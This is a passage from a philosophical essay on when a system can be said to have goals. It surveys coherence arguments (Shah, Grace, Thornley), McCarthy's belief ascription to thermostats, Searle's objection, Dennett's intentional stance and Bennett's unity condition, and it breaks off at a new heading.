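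Writers here most often cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences between lotteries that assign probabilities to outcomes. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that in a deterministic world most of the theorem's conditions have nothing to apply to. Preferences must still be transitive, so anyone who prefers history A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An observer can always satisfy this condition by ranking the history that actually occurred above all the others.

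Shah uses the construction to block the step from maximizing expected utility to pursuing a goal. His argument runs as follows:

1. For any policy, there is a utility function over histories that the policy maximizes.
2. The statement that a system maximizes the expectation of some utility function therefore rules out no policy.
3. Some policies are not goal-directed in the ordinary sense. A robot that constantly twitches is an example, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A".
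4. So the fact that one can describe a system as maximizing expected utility does not imply that it is goal-directed.

The third step is the most open to dispute, because Shah leaves "goal-directed" to intuition. If the twitching robot counts as having the goal of making exactly those twitches, then everything has a goal, and having one is no reason for alarm. The twitching robot also differs from a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible. A robot trying to do that might guard its power supply, but the twitching robot would do nothing to protect its own. If it breaks down, its matching utility function assigns the highest utility to the history that includes the breakdown.

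One might object that a twitching robot is not intelligent. Shah replies that it could contain a part that predicts the world very accurately but doesn't influence its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but no theorem about rational choice implies this. He also expects that a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple. So he accepts an inference to goal-directedness from a system's internal structure, although he criticizes inferring it merely because the system can be described as maximizing utility.

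In a 2019 reply, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed an important connection. He proposed calling a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximizer. By this definition, the twitching robot is not goal-directed, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the world and looks up which twitch has the highest utility. Shah objected that the best way to predict a system depends on what the observer knows. Some people can best predict a laptop by assuming it wants something, but that is no reason to expect laptops to take over the world. His objection does not rule out tests that prefer simpler descriptions, provided they do not depend on one observer's ignorance.

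Grace raised two other objections. First, Shah's argument concerns logical implication, whereas predictions about AI concern probabilities. Pressure toward coherence can make some behavior more likely even if it makes none impossible. Second, a system may look coherent from outside without being so, because coherence depends on whether its behavior fits its actual preferences and beliefs.

Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer can explain this by supposing that the program likes saying yes. But if it actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them inconsistently from one decision to the next, both the program and its makers have a reason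 to change its behavior. Grace also compares two parked cars, one holding a couple who are happy to sit there and the other a couple who cannot agree on where to go. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their dispute.

Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average. If a system sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes insists on giving fewer, it is more likely to settle on one exchange rate than to come to prefer some peculiar sequence of trades. She does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since she does not know how strong this pressure is and notes that humans remain incoherent in some of their choices. A system without anything like preferences might not be subject to the pressure at all.

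In the discussion below Grace's essay, she and Shah found they disagreed less than it had seemed. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, where outcomes have some influence on what a system does, from pursuing them consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that weakly having goals could lead to pursuing them this way, though he was unsure how strongly. He had been arguing against the claim that intelligence alone implies having goals even weakly.

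Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought the discussion lacked a more basic account of what it means for a real system to be an expected-utility maximizer. Shah had shown that a purely behavioral definition applies to everything. Grace had appealed to internal preferences, but she described them as a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo considered this another behavioral definition, open to the same criticism. He compared utility to the "health points" that video game characters lose when they take damage. Health points are clearly related to health, and one can prove theorems about them in a game, but a theorem that more points are better does not explain what a healthy liver is.

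Daniel Kokotajlo answered that proving doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that health points could help doctors set priorities, but he doubted that they would help anyone design an artificial liver. A utility function can likewise be valuable as a summary of a system's choices without corresponding to any part of the system. To support claims about how the system works or how to build one, the function must be connected to the mechanism, and no theorem about choices establishes that connection.

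### Preferences with gaps

Shah accepted that coherence implies maximizing expected utility but denied that this implies having goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the claim Shah accepted. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that agents who cannot be represented as expected-utility maximizers are liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

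The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences are consistent with maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

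Completeness is the axiom that Thornley thinks an agent could safely violate. It requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

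Such gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A- the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A- but has no preference between B and either of them. She first chooses between keeping A and moving on to a choice between B and A-. Her preferences allow her to move on and then take A-, which is worse than the A she gave up.

But nothing compels her to take A- either. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. So, having passed up A, she takes B. This policy protects her against every money pump that exploits gaps in her preferences. It also never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones.

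This is consistent with the construction, which provides a utility function for any deterministic policy, including Thornley's. No single assignment of numbers to A, A- and B can represent the agent's preferences, because B would have to equal both A and A-, but A must be higher than A-. Her choices still maximize a matching function over histories, which can take into account what she turned down earlier. Whether she counts as a maximizer depends on whether the utility function has to represent her preferences among the three options or only match her choices.

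Critics of Thornley have used this ambiguity against him. If preferences are just choices, then an agent who always takes B over A- after refusing A has in effect acquired a preference for B in that situation, and she no longer has a preferential gap between the two. Thornley's distinction holds only if a preference is more than a pattern of choices at one point in the agent's history. Her choices at other points support him, because if she has not turned down A, she may take either B or A-, and adding a dollar to one of them need not change that.

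According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects each step of the argument about advanced AI: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximizers will do. The matching function gives a simple reason to doubt the third step, because knowing that a system maximizes some utility function, without knowing which, doesn't help us predict its next action.

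### What triviality establishes

The rule machine, the search machine, the heat maximizer, the jammed heater and even a stone each maximize some utility function, so the existence of such a function cannot distinguish regulators from maximizers.

This kind of description also cannot show whether an objective is open-ended. The heat maximizer's matching function has a highest value of 1, which the machine attains by outputting 1 forever, so under this description even the heat maximizer can fully satisfy its objective. Conversely, if the rule machine earns a point for each matching action and never stops, its total grows without limit, so a thermostat becomes an open-ended maximizer of points.

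A behavioral test may still be able to separate the two kinds of machine. Every policy maximizes some function, but very few may maximize a function of a particular kind. For example, a function that always increases with the next temperature fits the heat maximizer and excludes the rule machine, just as Afriat's conditions exclude some shoppers. Such a test has to restrict which functions count, perhaps by limiting what utility can depend on or by preferring simpler descriptions. Whoever proposes the test must justify that restriction with something other than the fact that some function fits.

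The rule machine and the search machine will still pass or fail any such test together, since they share a policy.

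## McCarthy's thermostat: beliefs and goals ascribed by structure

One way to rule out empty descriptions of a machine is to require them to meet standards that can refer to the machine's internal states. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, set such standards for beliefs and goals in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He maintained that even a thermostat has beliefs, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy thinking.

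McCarthy distinguished legitimate ascriptions from useful ones. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure or behavior, or repair or improve it. Ascriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as a thermostat, and most useful for systems whose structure we know very incompletely. McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but of little use, because anyone can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it.

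### Beliefs in a program one can read

Someone who has a program's complete listing can predict its behavior by simulation, so beliefs may seem superfluous. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing them anyway:

- An observer who knows the program often cannot see its current state, and beliefs may be the easiest way to express what the observer does know about that state.
- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or the observer may not know enough about the environment to run one.
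- Beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.
- They may be the best way to express how one program differs from another.

McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides a computer's resources among many users. If it refuses to run a user's job, the reason might be that it believes the user doesn't want to run anything, has just had a turn or has used up their quota. A person can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the program works.

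McCarthy called all six reasons epistemological because they concern limits on what observers can find out and calculate. Better physics would not necessarily remove those limits. He imagined robots built inside Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The robots know the rule and the initial state of their whole world, but they cannot simulate that world as fast as it runs. A general method for predicting it faster would let a robot predict its own next move and then do something else. McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would therefore have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots, although he had no idea how to prove it.

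### The case against behavioral definitions

These reasons explain why someone would want to ascribe beliefs, but they do not define belief. McCarthy considered defining it by actual or potential behavior. He saw the appeal of this approach, which does not postulate unobservable internal states, but he rejected it for three reasons.

First, one mental quality can hide another, as when a person thinks someone is stupid but is too polite to say so. A behaviorist can answer that the opinion would come out in other circumstances, such as a conversation with a friend. McCarthy granted that such answers can deal with particular difficulties, but he thought the behaviorist's definitions stayed vague.

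Second, he asked readers to imagine a strict behaviorist trying to figure out an electronic computer. The behaviorist would make no progress by defining each of its qualities by behavior. He would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and input and output devices all at once, then compare the whole scheme's predictions with experiment. This is good advice about discovery, but a behaviorist could follow it. Rosenblueth and colleagues, for example, used behavior as evidence for a hypothesis about the cerebellum while still defining purpose by behavior.

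The third reason, the designer's argument, is that the qualities a programmer builds in are only one of many ways to get the desired behavior. McCarthy called this the "clincher" for AI. It is the only one of the three reasons that applies to the rule machine and the search machine, which implement the same policy in different ways. McCarthy added that a program does not always produce the behavior its designer wanted, so it can have a quality without showing the behavior that quality was meant to produce.

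### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy's alternative starts with a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine believes the sentence p in state s. For a single machine, B could be a list that pairs internal states with sentences. The observer chooses the language of the sentences, and the machine need not store them in any form. McCarthy thought it impossible to define a single predicate that gives the beliefs of every machine in every environment.

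Instead, McCarthy proposed a second predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good account of belief for machine M in world W. He called this a second-order structural definition. It is second-order because β applies to another predicate, B, and structural because B refers to the machine's states. An ascription can be good even if the beliefs are false, as long as they are the beliefs we would expect such a machine to have.

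McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram. The solver guesses both a cipher and a message, and accepts the solution if the message is plausible. There may be no solution, or more than one. If several versions of B are reasonably good, the machine counts as believing p only if it believes p under all of them.

He gave β only in outline, as a set of criteria for B:

- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, and should include the obvious consequences of some of them.
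- They should change in a reasonable way. New beliefs should follow from old ones or come from observation or communication, and the whole set should not change too quickly.
- Some beliefs can express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine should then do what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behavior this explains, the better.
- If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless the observer has also given it a goal that involves lying.
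- The ascription should be economical. It should use few beliefs, and they should change as little as possible while still accounting for the machine's behavior and internal changes.

McCarthy uses economy as a reason not to ascribe beliefs to stones. Suppose that B₂ includes every belief in B₁ and some more, so that B₁(s, p) implies B₂(s, p) for all s and p, but not the other way round. If B₁ accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B₂ accounts for, McCarthy prefers B₁. Now let B₂ say that a stone believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, and let B₁ give it no beliefs at all. The stone does not change or act, so the extra beliefs explain nothing and B₁ is preferable. The stone therefore fails this test for having beliefs, even though it maximizes a utility function as well as anything else does.

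The comparison is less decisive when neither set of beliefs contains the other, or when the larger set explains a little more. The rule machine outputs -0.5 at x = 1. The belief that the room is one degree too warm, together with the goal of having it at the setpoint, explains why the machine cools the room. It does not explain why the machine cools it by only half a degree when a full degree would reach the setpoint at once. A second goal, to save effort, would explain that, but McCarthy gave no rule for deciding whether the better explanation is worth the extra goal. (Later researchers have proposed formal measures for such trade-offs.)

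### Three beliefs and a goal

The simplest B gives McCarthy's thermostat, with its two-degree band around the set temperature, three possible beliefs. With the dial at 20, they are:

| Temperature at the thermostat | Belief | Message to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 19 or lower | "The room is too cold" | Heat on |
| Between 19 and 21 | "The room is OK" | None |
| 21 or higher | "The room is too hot" | Heat off |

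He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. The ascription meets the criteria well, because the thermostat never holds two of these beliefs at once, each belief comes from observation, and the messages serve the goal. McCarthy gave the thermostat no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. At 20 degrees it therefore has the same belief whether the room has been warming or cooling. On this account, the record of the past is in the furnace, which stays as the last message left it.

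The ascription has some use even here, because it applies to thermostats in general. One thermostat may contain a strip of metal that bends as it warms, and another may use an electronic sensor. Their mechanisms have little in common, but the same three beliefs and the same goal fit both. McCarthy preferred a belief predicate that covers a family of machines to one that covers a single machine.

Ascribing beliefs and goals to a heating system is more informative when the system has a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. All three explanations fit the overheated rooms, but they call for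 different repairs. McCarthy did not say that the system knew it had failed, since nothing in it registered the failure. He solved the problem temporarily by turning off the whole system until the house had cooled and then letting both parts warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same but lacked the knowledge.

McCarthy also considered a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. The house gets no heat at any temperature, yet he wanted to say that the thermostat still knows when the room is too cold, because saying so could help someone fix it. A behaviorist could agree, since the signal at the thermostat's own terminals still changes with the temperature. But to call the whole installation a broken temperature control system rather than a collection of parts, McCarthy had to appeal to our concept of what it is. We have to make the same appeal to call a badly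 tuned device a regulator when it overshoots further at every step.

A machine's complexity does not determine whether it is a candidate for beliefs. McCarthy remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats, but that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that the many changes inside a car mostly follow what the driver does, so ascribing a goal and a few beliefs about the road to the car would not explain where it goes. Cruise control, which regulates the car's speed, is an exception.

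### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs. He did so in passing in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he argued that a man could carry on a written conversation in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any Chinese. He wrote that the study of the mind begins with such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument.

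Searle held that the difference between mental and nonmental systems must be intrinsic to them. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat hurricanes as mental and people as nonmental. He suggested that we say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature only because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. Real beliefs, he argued, have content and conditions under which they are true, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He also argued that if beliefs are everywhere, AI cannot explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

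In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misunderstood him by extending his claim about beliefs to telephones, light switches and adding machines. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a system only when they satisfied suitable axioms and were the best way to express what someone knew about the system. A thermostat sometimes meets this condition. For example, a child can learn that holding a candle under it will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that it turns off the furnace.

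This reply addresses the charge that beliefs are everywhere. The candle also shows that the thermostat's belief can be false, so it has a truth condition. But the thermostat could not be nervous or dogmatic, and McCarthy conceded that it does not understand the concept "too cold", whose structure belongs to our language. He ascribed mental qualities one at a time and refused to make belief depend on having the others. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would invent numbers just to count sets with one member or none, but the number system is better for including both. Someone who shares Searle's starting point can accept the comparison and still deny that the thermostat has beliefs.

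The objection that beliefs depend on the observer matters more for telling regulators from maximizers, because it applies equally to goals. McCarthy answers it by extending the comparison with cryptograms. A simple substitution cipher has a unique solution at around 20 letters, according to McCarthy's notes on Searle (1986). In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argued that most artifacts likewise have only one intentional interpretation, and that objects produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have a non-trivial one. A hurricane would then have no non-trivial interpretation, whatever an observer wished.

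A thermostat with three states is like a very short cryptogram, however, and McCarthy had made an exception for those from the start. He mentioned a second B for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and was not sure which B was better. A third version makes the beliefs about the air next to the sensor instead of the room. The candle then doesn't give the thermostat a false belief, because the air there really is too hot. This version has as many beliefs as the original and explains the messages equally well. If the original and third versions are both reasonably good, McCarthy's rule that they must agree leaves the thermostat without a belief about the room.

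McCarthy's preference for families of machines might decide between the two beliefs. Some thermostats average the readings of several sensors. "The room is too hot" fits both these and ordinary thermostats, while "the air next to the sensor is too hot" fits only the ordinary ones. But the observer has to decide which machines belong to the family, and will probably choose them by what people use them for. To that extent, Searle was right that our purposes affect what we say about thermostats.

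### A goal without a choice among actions

If McCarthy's criteria are sound, a regulator can have a goal in a sense that excludes stones and does not depend on the mere existence of a utility function. These criteria are easy to meet. The thermostat has no belief about what its messages do to the room, so on a strict reading it cannot do what it *believes* will achieve its goal. For McCarthy, it was enough that its actions accorded with the goal, and it did not have to consider any other action.

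McCarthy wanted to treat internal changes as changes of belief where this is reasonable, so an observer can say that at x = 1 the search machine forms a belief about the cost of each candidate output in turn. The rule machine goes straight from x = 1 to the output -0.5. It has no intermediate states for such beliefs to account for, so economy rules them out. β can therefore permit different beliefs for two machines with the same policy, which no behavioral criterion can do.

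However, β does not imply that beliefs about alternatives make a machine a maximizer. Under the heading of free will, McCarthy discussed programs that determine their options, examine the consequences and decide which is most favorable, but he did not make this kind of choice a condition of having goals.

The criteria also don't treat open-ended goals as special. "It would be good if the room were hotter" has the same form as "It would be good if the room were OK". The case for ascribing a goal is stronger for the thermostat, because its messages vary with the temperature and the ascribed beliefs explain how. The heat maximizer outputs 1 at every temperature, exactly like the jammed heater, so beliefs about the temperature would explain nothing about its output. Ascribing any beliefs to it would be economical only if an observer found that it compares candidate actions internally.

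## Dennett's intentional stance: goals as predictive patterns

McCarthy wanted beliefs and goals to fit a machine's internal states as well as its behavior, but Daniel Dennett required only that they help someone predict what the machine will do. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced this idea with the example of a person playing chess against a computer who wants to know its next move. The player can try to predict the move from three stances.

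Using the physical stance, the player would predict the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This means following the electricity through every component until the machine prints its answer, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The physical stance is more useful when something goes wrong. It is the only stance that lets the player predict that a flooded computer will not play.

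From the design stance, the player would ignore the materials, assume that every part does its job, and work through the program's instructions. People constantly predict simpler devices in a similar way. Dennett (1981) observed in *True Believers* that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, however, the prediction has to come from physics.

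From the intentional stance, the player also assumes that the design is good, and works out the most rational move given the aims of chess and the computer's information. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was a player's best hope of beating them.

In *True Believers*, an intentional prediction has four steps:

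1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. These are mostly truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we predict that it will go for the cheese without knowing anything about its brain. The method often can't narrow the prediction to a single action. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable.

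The method also works on the rule machine, which outputs -x/2. At x = 1, an observer can ascribe to it the belief that the room is one degree too warm and the desire to reduce both deviation and effort. The observer then compares possible outputs, as the search machine does, and correctly predicts -0.5 because it serves this desire best. The rule machine produces -0.5 just by applying its formula. A successful intentional prediction is therefore no evidence that the system itself compared any options. Dennett accepted this consequence in 1971, writing that such predictions do not rely on any particular picture of a system's design, so their success can neither confirm nor disconfirm one.

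### Believers and lecterns

In 1971, Dennett left open whether chess computers really have beliefs. He claimed only that people can predict their behavior by ascribing beliefs to them, and he called the decision to do so pragmatic. Ten years later, he went further and argued in *True Believers* that if the intentional strategy reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behavior, the system is a believer in the fullest sense. To believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. The same holds for desires, so a system's goals are those included in its most predictive interpretation.

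Dennett applied the intentional stance to clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also gave the example of lightning, which an electrician had told him always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. He saw no point in sorting these cases into real believers and things we merely treat as believers, since the stance works at least a little on all of them.

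But the definition has to exclude something, and Dennett tested it on the lectern in front of him. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If predicting its behavior this way is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one.

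Dennett answered that the strategy doesn't help us predict the lectern any better than we already could. We knew that it would do nothing, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. The matching utility function, which rewards exactly what a policy prescribes, has the same defect. Pushing the lectern into a corner also reveals the defect. An agent that wanted to be at its old place would try to return. The lectern stays in the corner, so anyone who still wants to call it an agent has to add that it now believes the corner is the center of the world.

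This answer creates a new difficulty because it depends on what the observer already knows. Someone with little mechanical aptitude may find it helpful to think of a thermostat as wanting a warm room, but an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing by it. Dennett thought it intolerable that a thing could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

### Nozick's Martians

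The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised this difficulty with a story about Martians who understand human beings as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles, and they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will record the closing stock prices without needing to suppose that anyone wants to buy or sell. So from their point of view, people don't seem to have beliefs.

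Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict how his fingers and vocal cords will move. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have overlooked a real pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who knows every detail of one spark plug but does not realize that other devices would work in the same socket.

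He also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human who both overhear a telephone call. A woman learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and every near-collision on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

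An audience member at Oxford objected that a Martian who included the human in his calculations would have foreseen her prediction too. Dennett agreed but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a body with so little information about the traffic could produce a true sentence about the car.

The Martian could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used other words or another telephone, and discover that the market would have reacted in the same way. He would then have found the pattern using only physics. This supports Dennett's claim that the pattern is objective, but it counts against his stronger claim that the pattern can be described only from the intentional stance, unless grouping the orders together already amounts to taking that stance.

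### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used information theory to address the objection that patterns exist only in the observer's mind. He printed six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. All six were based on five black bars on white, but a program had added a different amount of random error to most of them. The simplest way to transmit such a picture is a bit map, which gives the color of every dot and takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if no one ever thinks of that description.

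If nine of the 900 dots are wrong, a sender can describe the bars and list the exceptions at about ten bits each. The exceptions take 90 bits, so the whole message is far shorter than 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions this way would take 2,250 bits, but a better code could describe them in about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern. In Dennett's noisiest picture, describing the bars no longer shortens the message.

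Dennett pointed out that giving each picture a name and transmitting only the name would not save bits in general, because a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and these names would take 900 bits. A matching utility function is a name of this kind. Specifying it requires specifying the whole policy, so it is never shorter than a description of the policy.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated pattern with few. Both get rich, and there may be no reason to say that only one of them is right. A householder who thinks that the rule machine "wants the room at the setpoint" is like Jones. She correctly predicts when it will heat, cool or do nothing, but at x = 1 she would expect it to remove the whole degree at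 once. An engineer who knows the formula -x/2 would correctly expect it to remove half a degree.

Because the standard is this tolerant, it does not exclude the lectern. A record of the lectern's position at every second is highly repetitive, and "it wants to stay here, so it stays" is much shorter than the record. But "it stays here" is shorter still and predicts just as well. Excluding the lectern on that ground requires comparing descriptions with each other and not only with the bit map. Dennett gave no general rule for such comparisons, though Orseau and colleagues later built a Bayesian one.

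The intentional stance saves an enormous amount of calculation in more complex cases. Dennett described a chess computer built inside Conway's Life, the grid of cells that McCarthy had used for his imaginary robots. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or could recognize it as a chess player and just look for the best move. The shortcut is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

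The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a pattern of structures that correspond to the beliefs and cause the behavior. Dennett denied that the success of intentional predictions implies that such structures exist. Birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics without containing any statement of them, and a brain shaped by natural selection could likewise conform to rules of good reasoning. The rule machine is a small example, since it minimizes a quantity that nothing inside it represents.

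### A thermostat that buys its own fuel

In *True Believers*, Dennett argued that his criterion puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer", even though it seems so far to have little to do with structure. He reached this conclusion by imagining a thermostat that is gradually improved.

Dennett thought it too generous to credit an ordinary thermostat with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. We can say only that it believes some A is too F, and that it does K when it wants A to be less F. The belief is about a particular boiler only because someone has attached the device to that boiler.

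He then added further connections to the world:

- An eye lets the thermostat notice people who are huddled and shivering, and an ear lets people tell it that they are cold.
- Some knowledge of geography lets it conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December.
- It can choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

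Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else. A system that detects shivering people and orders fuel could hardly regulate a train. If someone moved it to a very different setting, its sensors would register the change and its internal state would change too. Eventually only one interpretation of its states works in practice, and then we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett saw no "magic moment" between the thermostat and human beings at which real representation begins.

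The difficulty of building such a system constrains its structure. Unlike a detector for shivering, a general sense of sight requires vast internal complexity. Dennett noted that ten percent more inputs or kinds of behavior can make the inside of a system more complex by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite and fast, so they must have some economical way of representing things. Dennett expected that brains would turn out to use some version of a language-like code, but insisted that this was an empirical guess. A table listing a response to every situation would avoid the constraint in principle, but would be far too large to build.

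Dennett's criterion is behavioral, because whether a system has goals depends only on whether attributing goals to it predicts what it does. He is still hard to classify, because any system that meets this criterion in a rich environment will almost certainly have a complex internal organization. This is hard to reconcile with his 1971 remark that a successful prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design. If only complex systems can meet the criterion in a rich environment, then meeting it there is evidence against the simplest designs.

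Readers of Dennett differ over how much a system's agency depends on the observer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay about Dennett for AI safety researchers, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only about how well the stance works for a given observer. Dennett put more weight on the objective side, writing that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would succeed are "perfectly objective".

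On Dennett's view, the rule machine and the search machine differ in design but have the same goals, since whatever predicts one machine's behavior predicts the other's. The search does not bring the second machine any closer to having beliefs about temperature, because its calculation would work just as well if x were the error in a tank's water level and u the amount of water pumped in. The same is true of the rule machine's calculation.

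The simple heat maximizer resembles the lectern. "It wants as much heat as possible" correctly predicts an output of 1 at every temperature, but so does "it always outputs 1", which also describes a heater with a jammed switch. If an engineer gives the heat maximizer the thermostat's new abilities, however, the desire for heat predicts that it will shut the windows in July and keep ordering fuel while the occupants complain, neither of which the improved thermostat would do. So the difference between a bounded goal and an open-ended one can be a real pattern in behavior, and a richer environment makes it much easier to see.

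### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett shared Dennett's general approach but thought it should exclude thermostats. Chemical explanations of an animal's movements are deeper and more precise than explanations by wants and beliefs, so why not always prefer them? In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) complained that Dennett sometimes answered by appealing to our ignorance of the chemistry and sometimes wrote as though the intentional stance needed no justification.

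Bennett's own justification is that goals can unify otherwise disparate behavior. Consider an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single link between a stimulus and a movement covers everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal responds to various smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing. In each of these episodes, the animal could get food and did something that got it. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just this set of episodes. Bennett's "unity condition" requires goals to unify behavior in this way.

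Bennett allowed for mistakes by requiring only that each situation resemble, as far as the animal can perceive, one in which its movement would bring food. An animal that catches flies may therefore snap at a piece of bark blowing past. To find out whether it wants flies or just anything small and dark, he would look at the rest of its behavior. If it pursues flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies.

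This helps with surplus goals, such as the rule machine's apparent goal of an idle heater. Nothing else the rule machine does could settle whether its goal is an idle heater or the right temperature. The improved thermostat's other behavior does settle the question, because it buys fuel, which it would not do if its only goal were an idle boiler.

A group of past episodes might also have food in common by accident, in which case nobody could use the pattern to predict new behavior. If an animal has run, swum and climbed for food, why expect it to dig for food tomorrow? Bennett gave two possible reasons. Evolution may have preserved its various mechanisms because they got food for its ancestors, or the animal may have learned from experience which movements bring food. (He set aside deliberate creation, although he granted that one form of it would serve as well. An engineer's design could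 presumably play this part for a machine.)

The ordinary thermostat fails the unity condition because one mechanism explains everything it does, but Bennett still ranked it above a vending machine. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, had described a coin detector that accepts American quarters and, after a move to Panama, quarter-balboas of the same size and weight. They argued that only its users' intentions determine which coins it accepts by mistake. Bennett objected that the machine has no goal because it does nothing to get coins. A thermostat has at least the rudiments of a goal, since we can describe it as doing one thing to bring about another.

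All three simple machines fail the condition. The formula -x/2, with its limits, covers every output of the rule machine and the search machine, and "it outputs 1" covers the heat maximizer. The search machine would still fail if we looked inside it, because it applies one procedure to every input. The condition therefore tests for variety of behavior, and explicit search alone does not satisfy it. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as one mechanism. Bennett would not want to disqualify a creature because its brain is a single organ, or a large program because it is a single program. He accepted that talk of goals can be more or less justified, but insisted that for some things it is not justified at all.

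### Stich and the two robots

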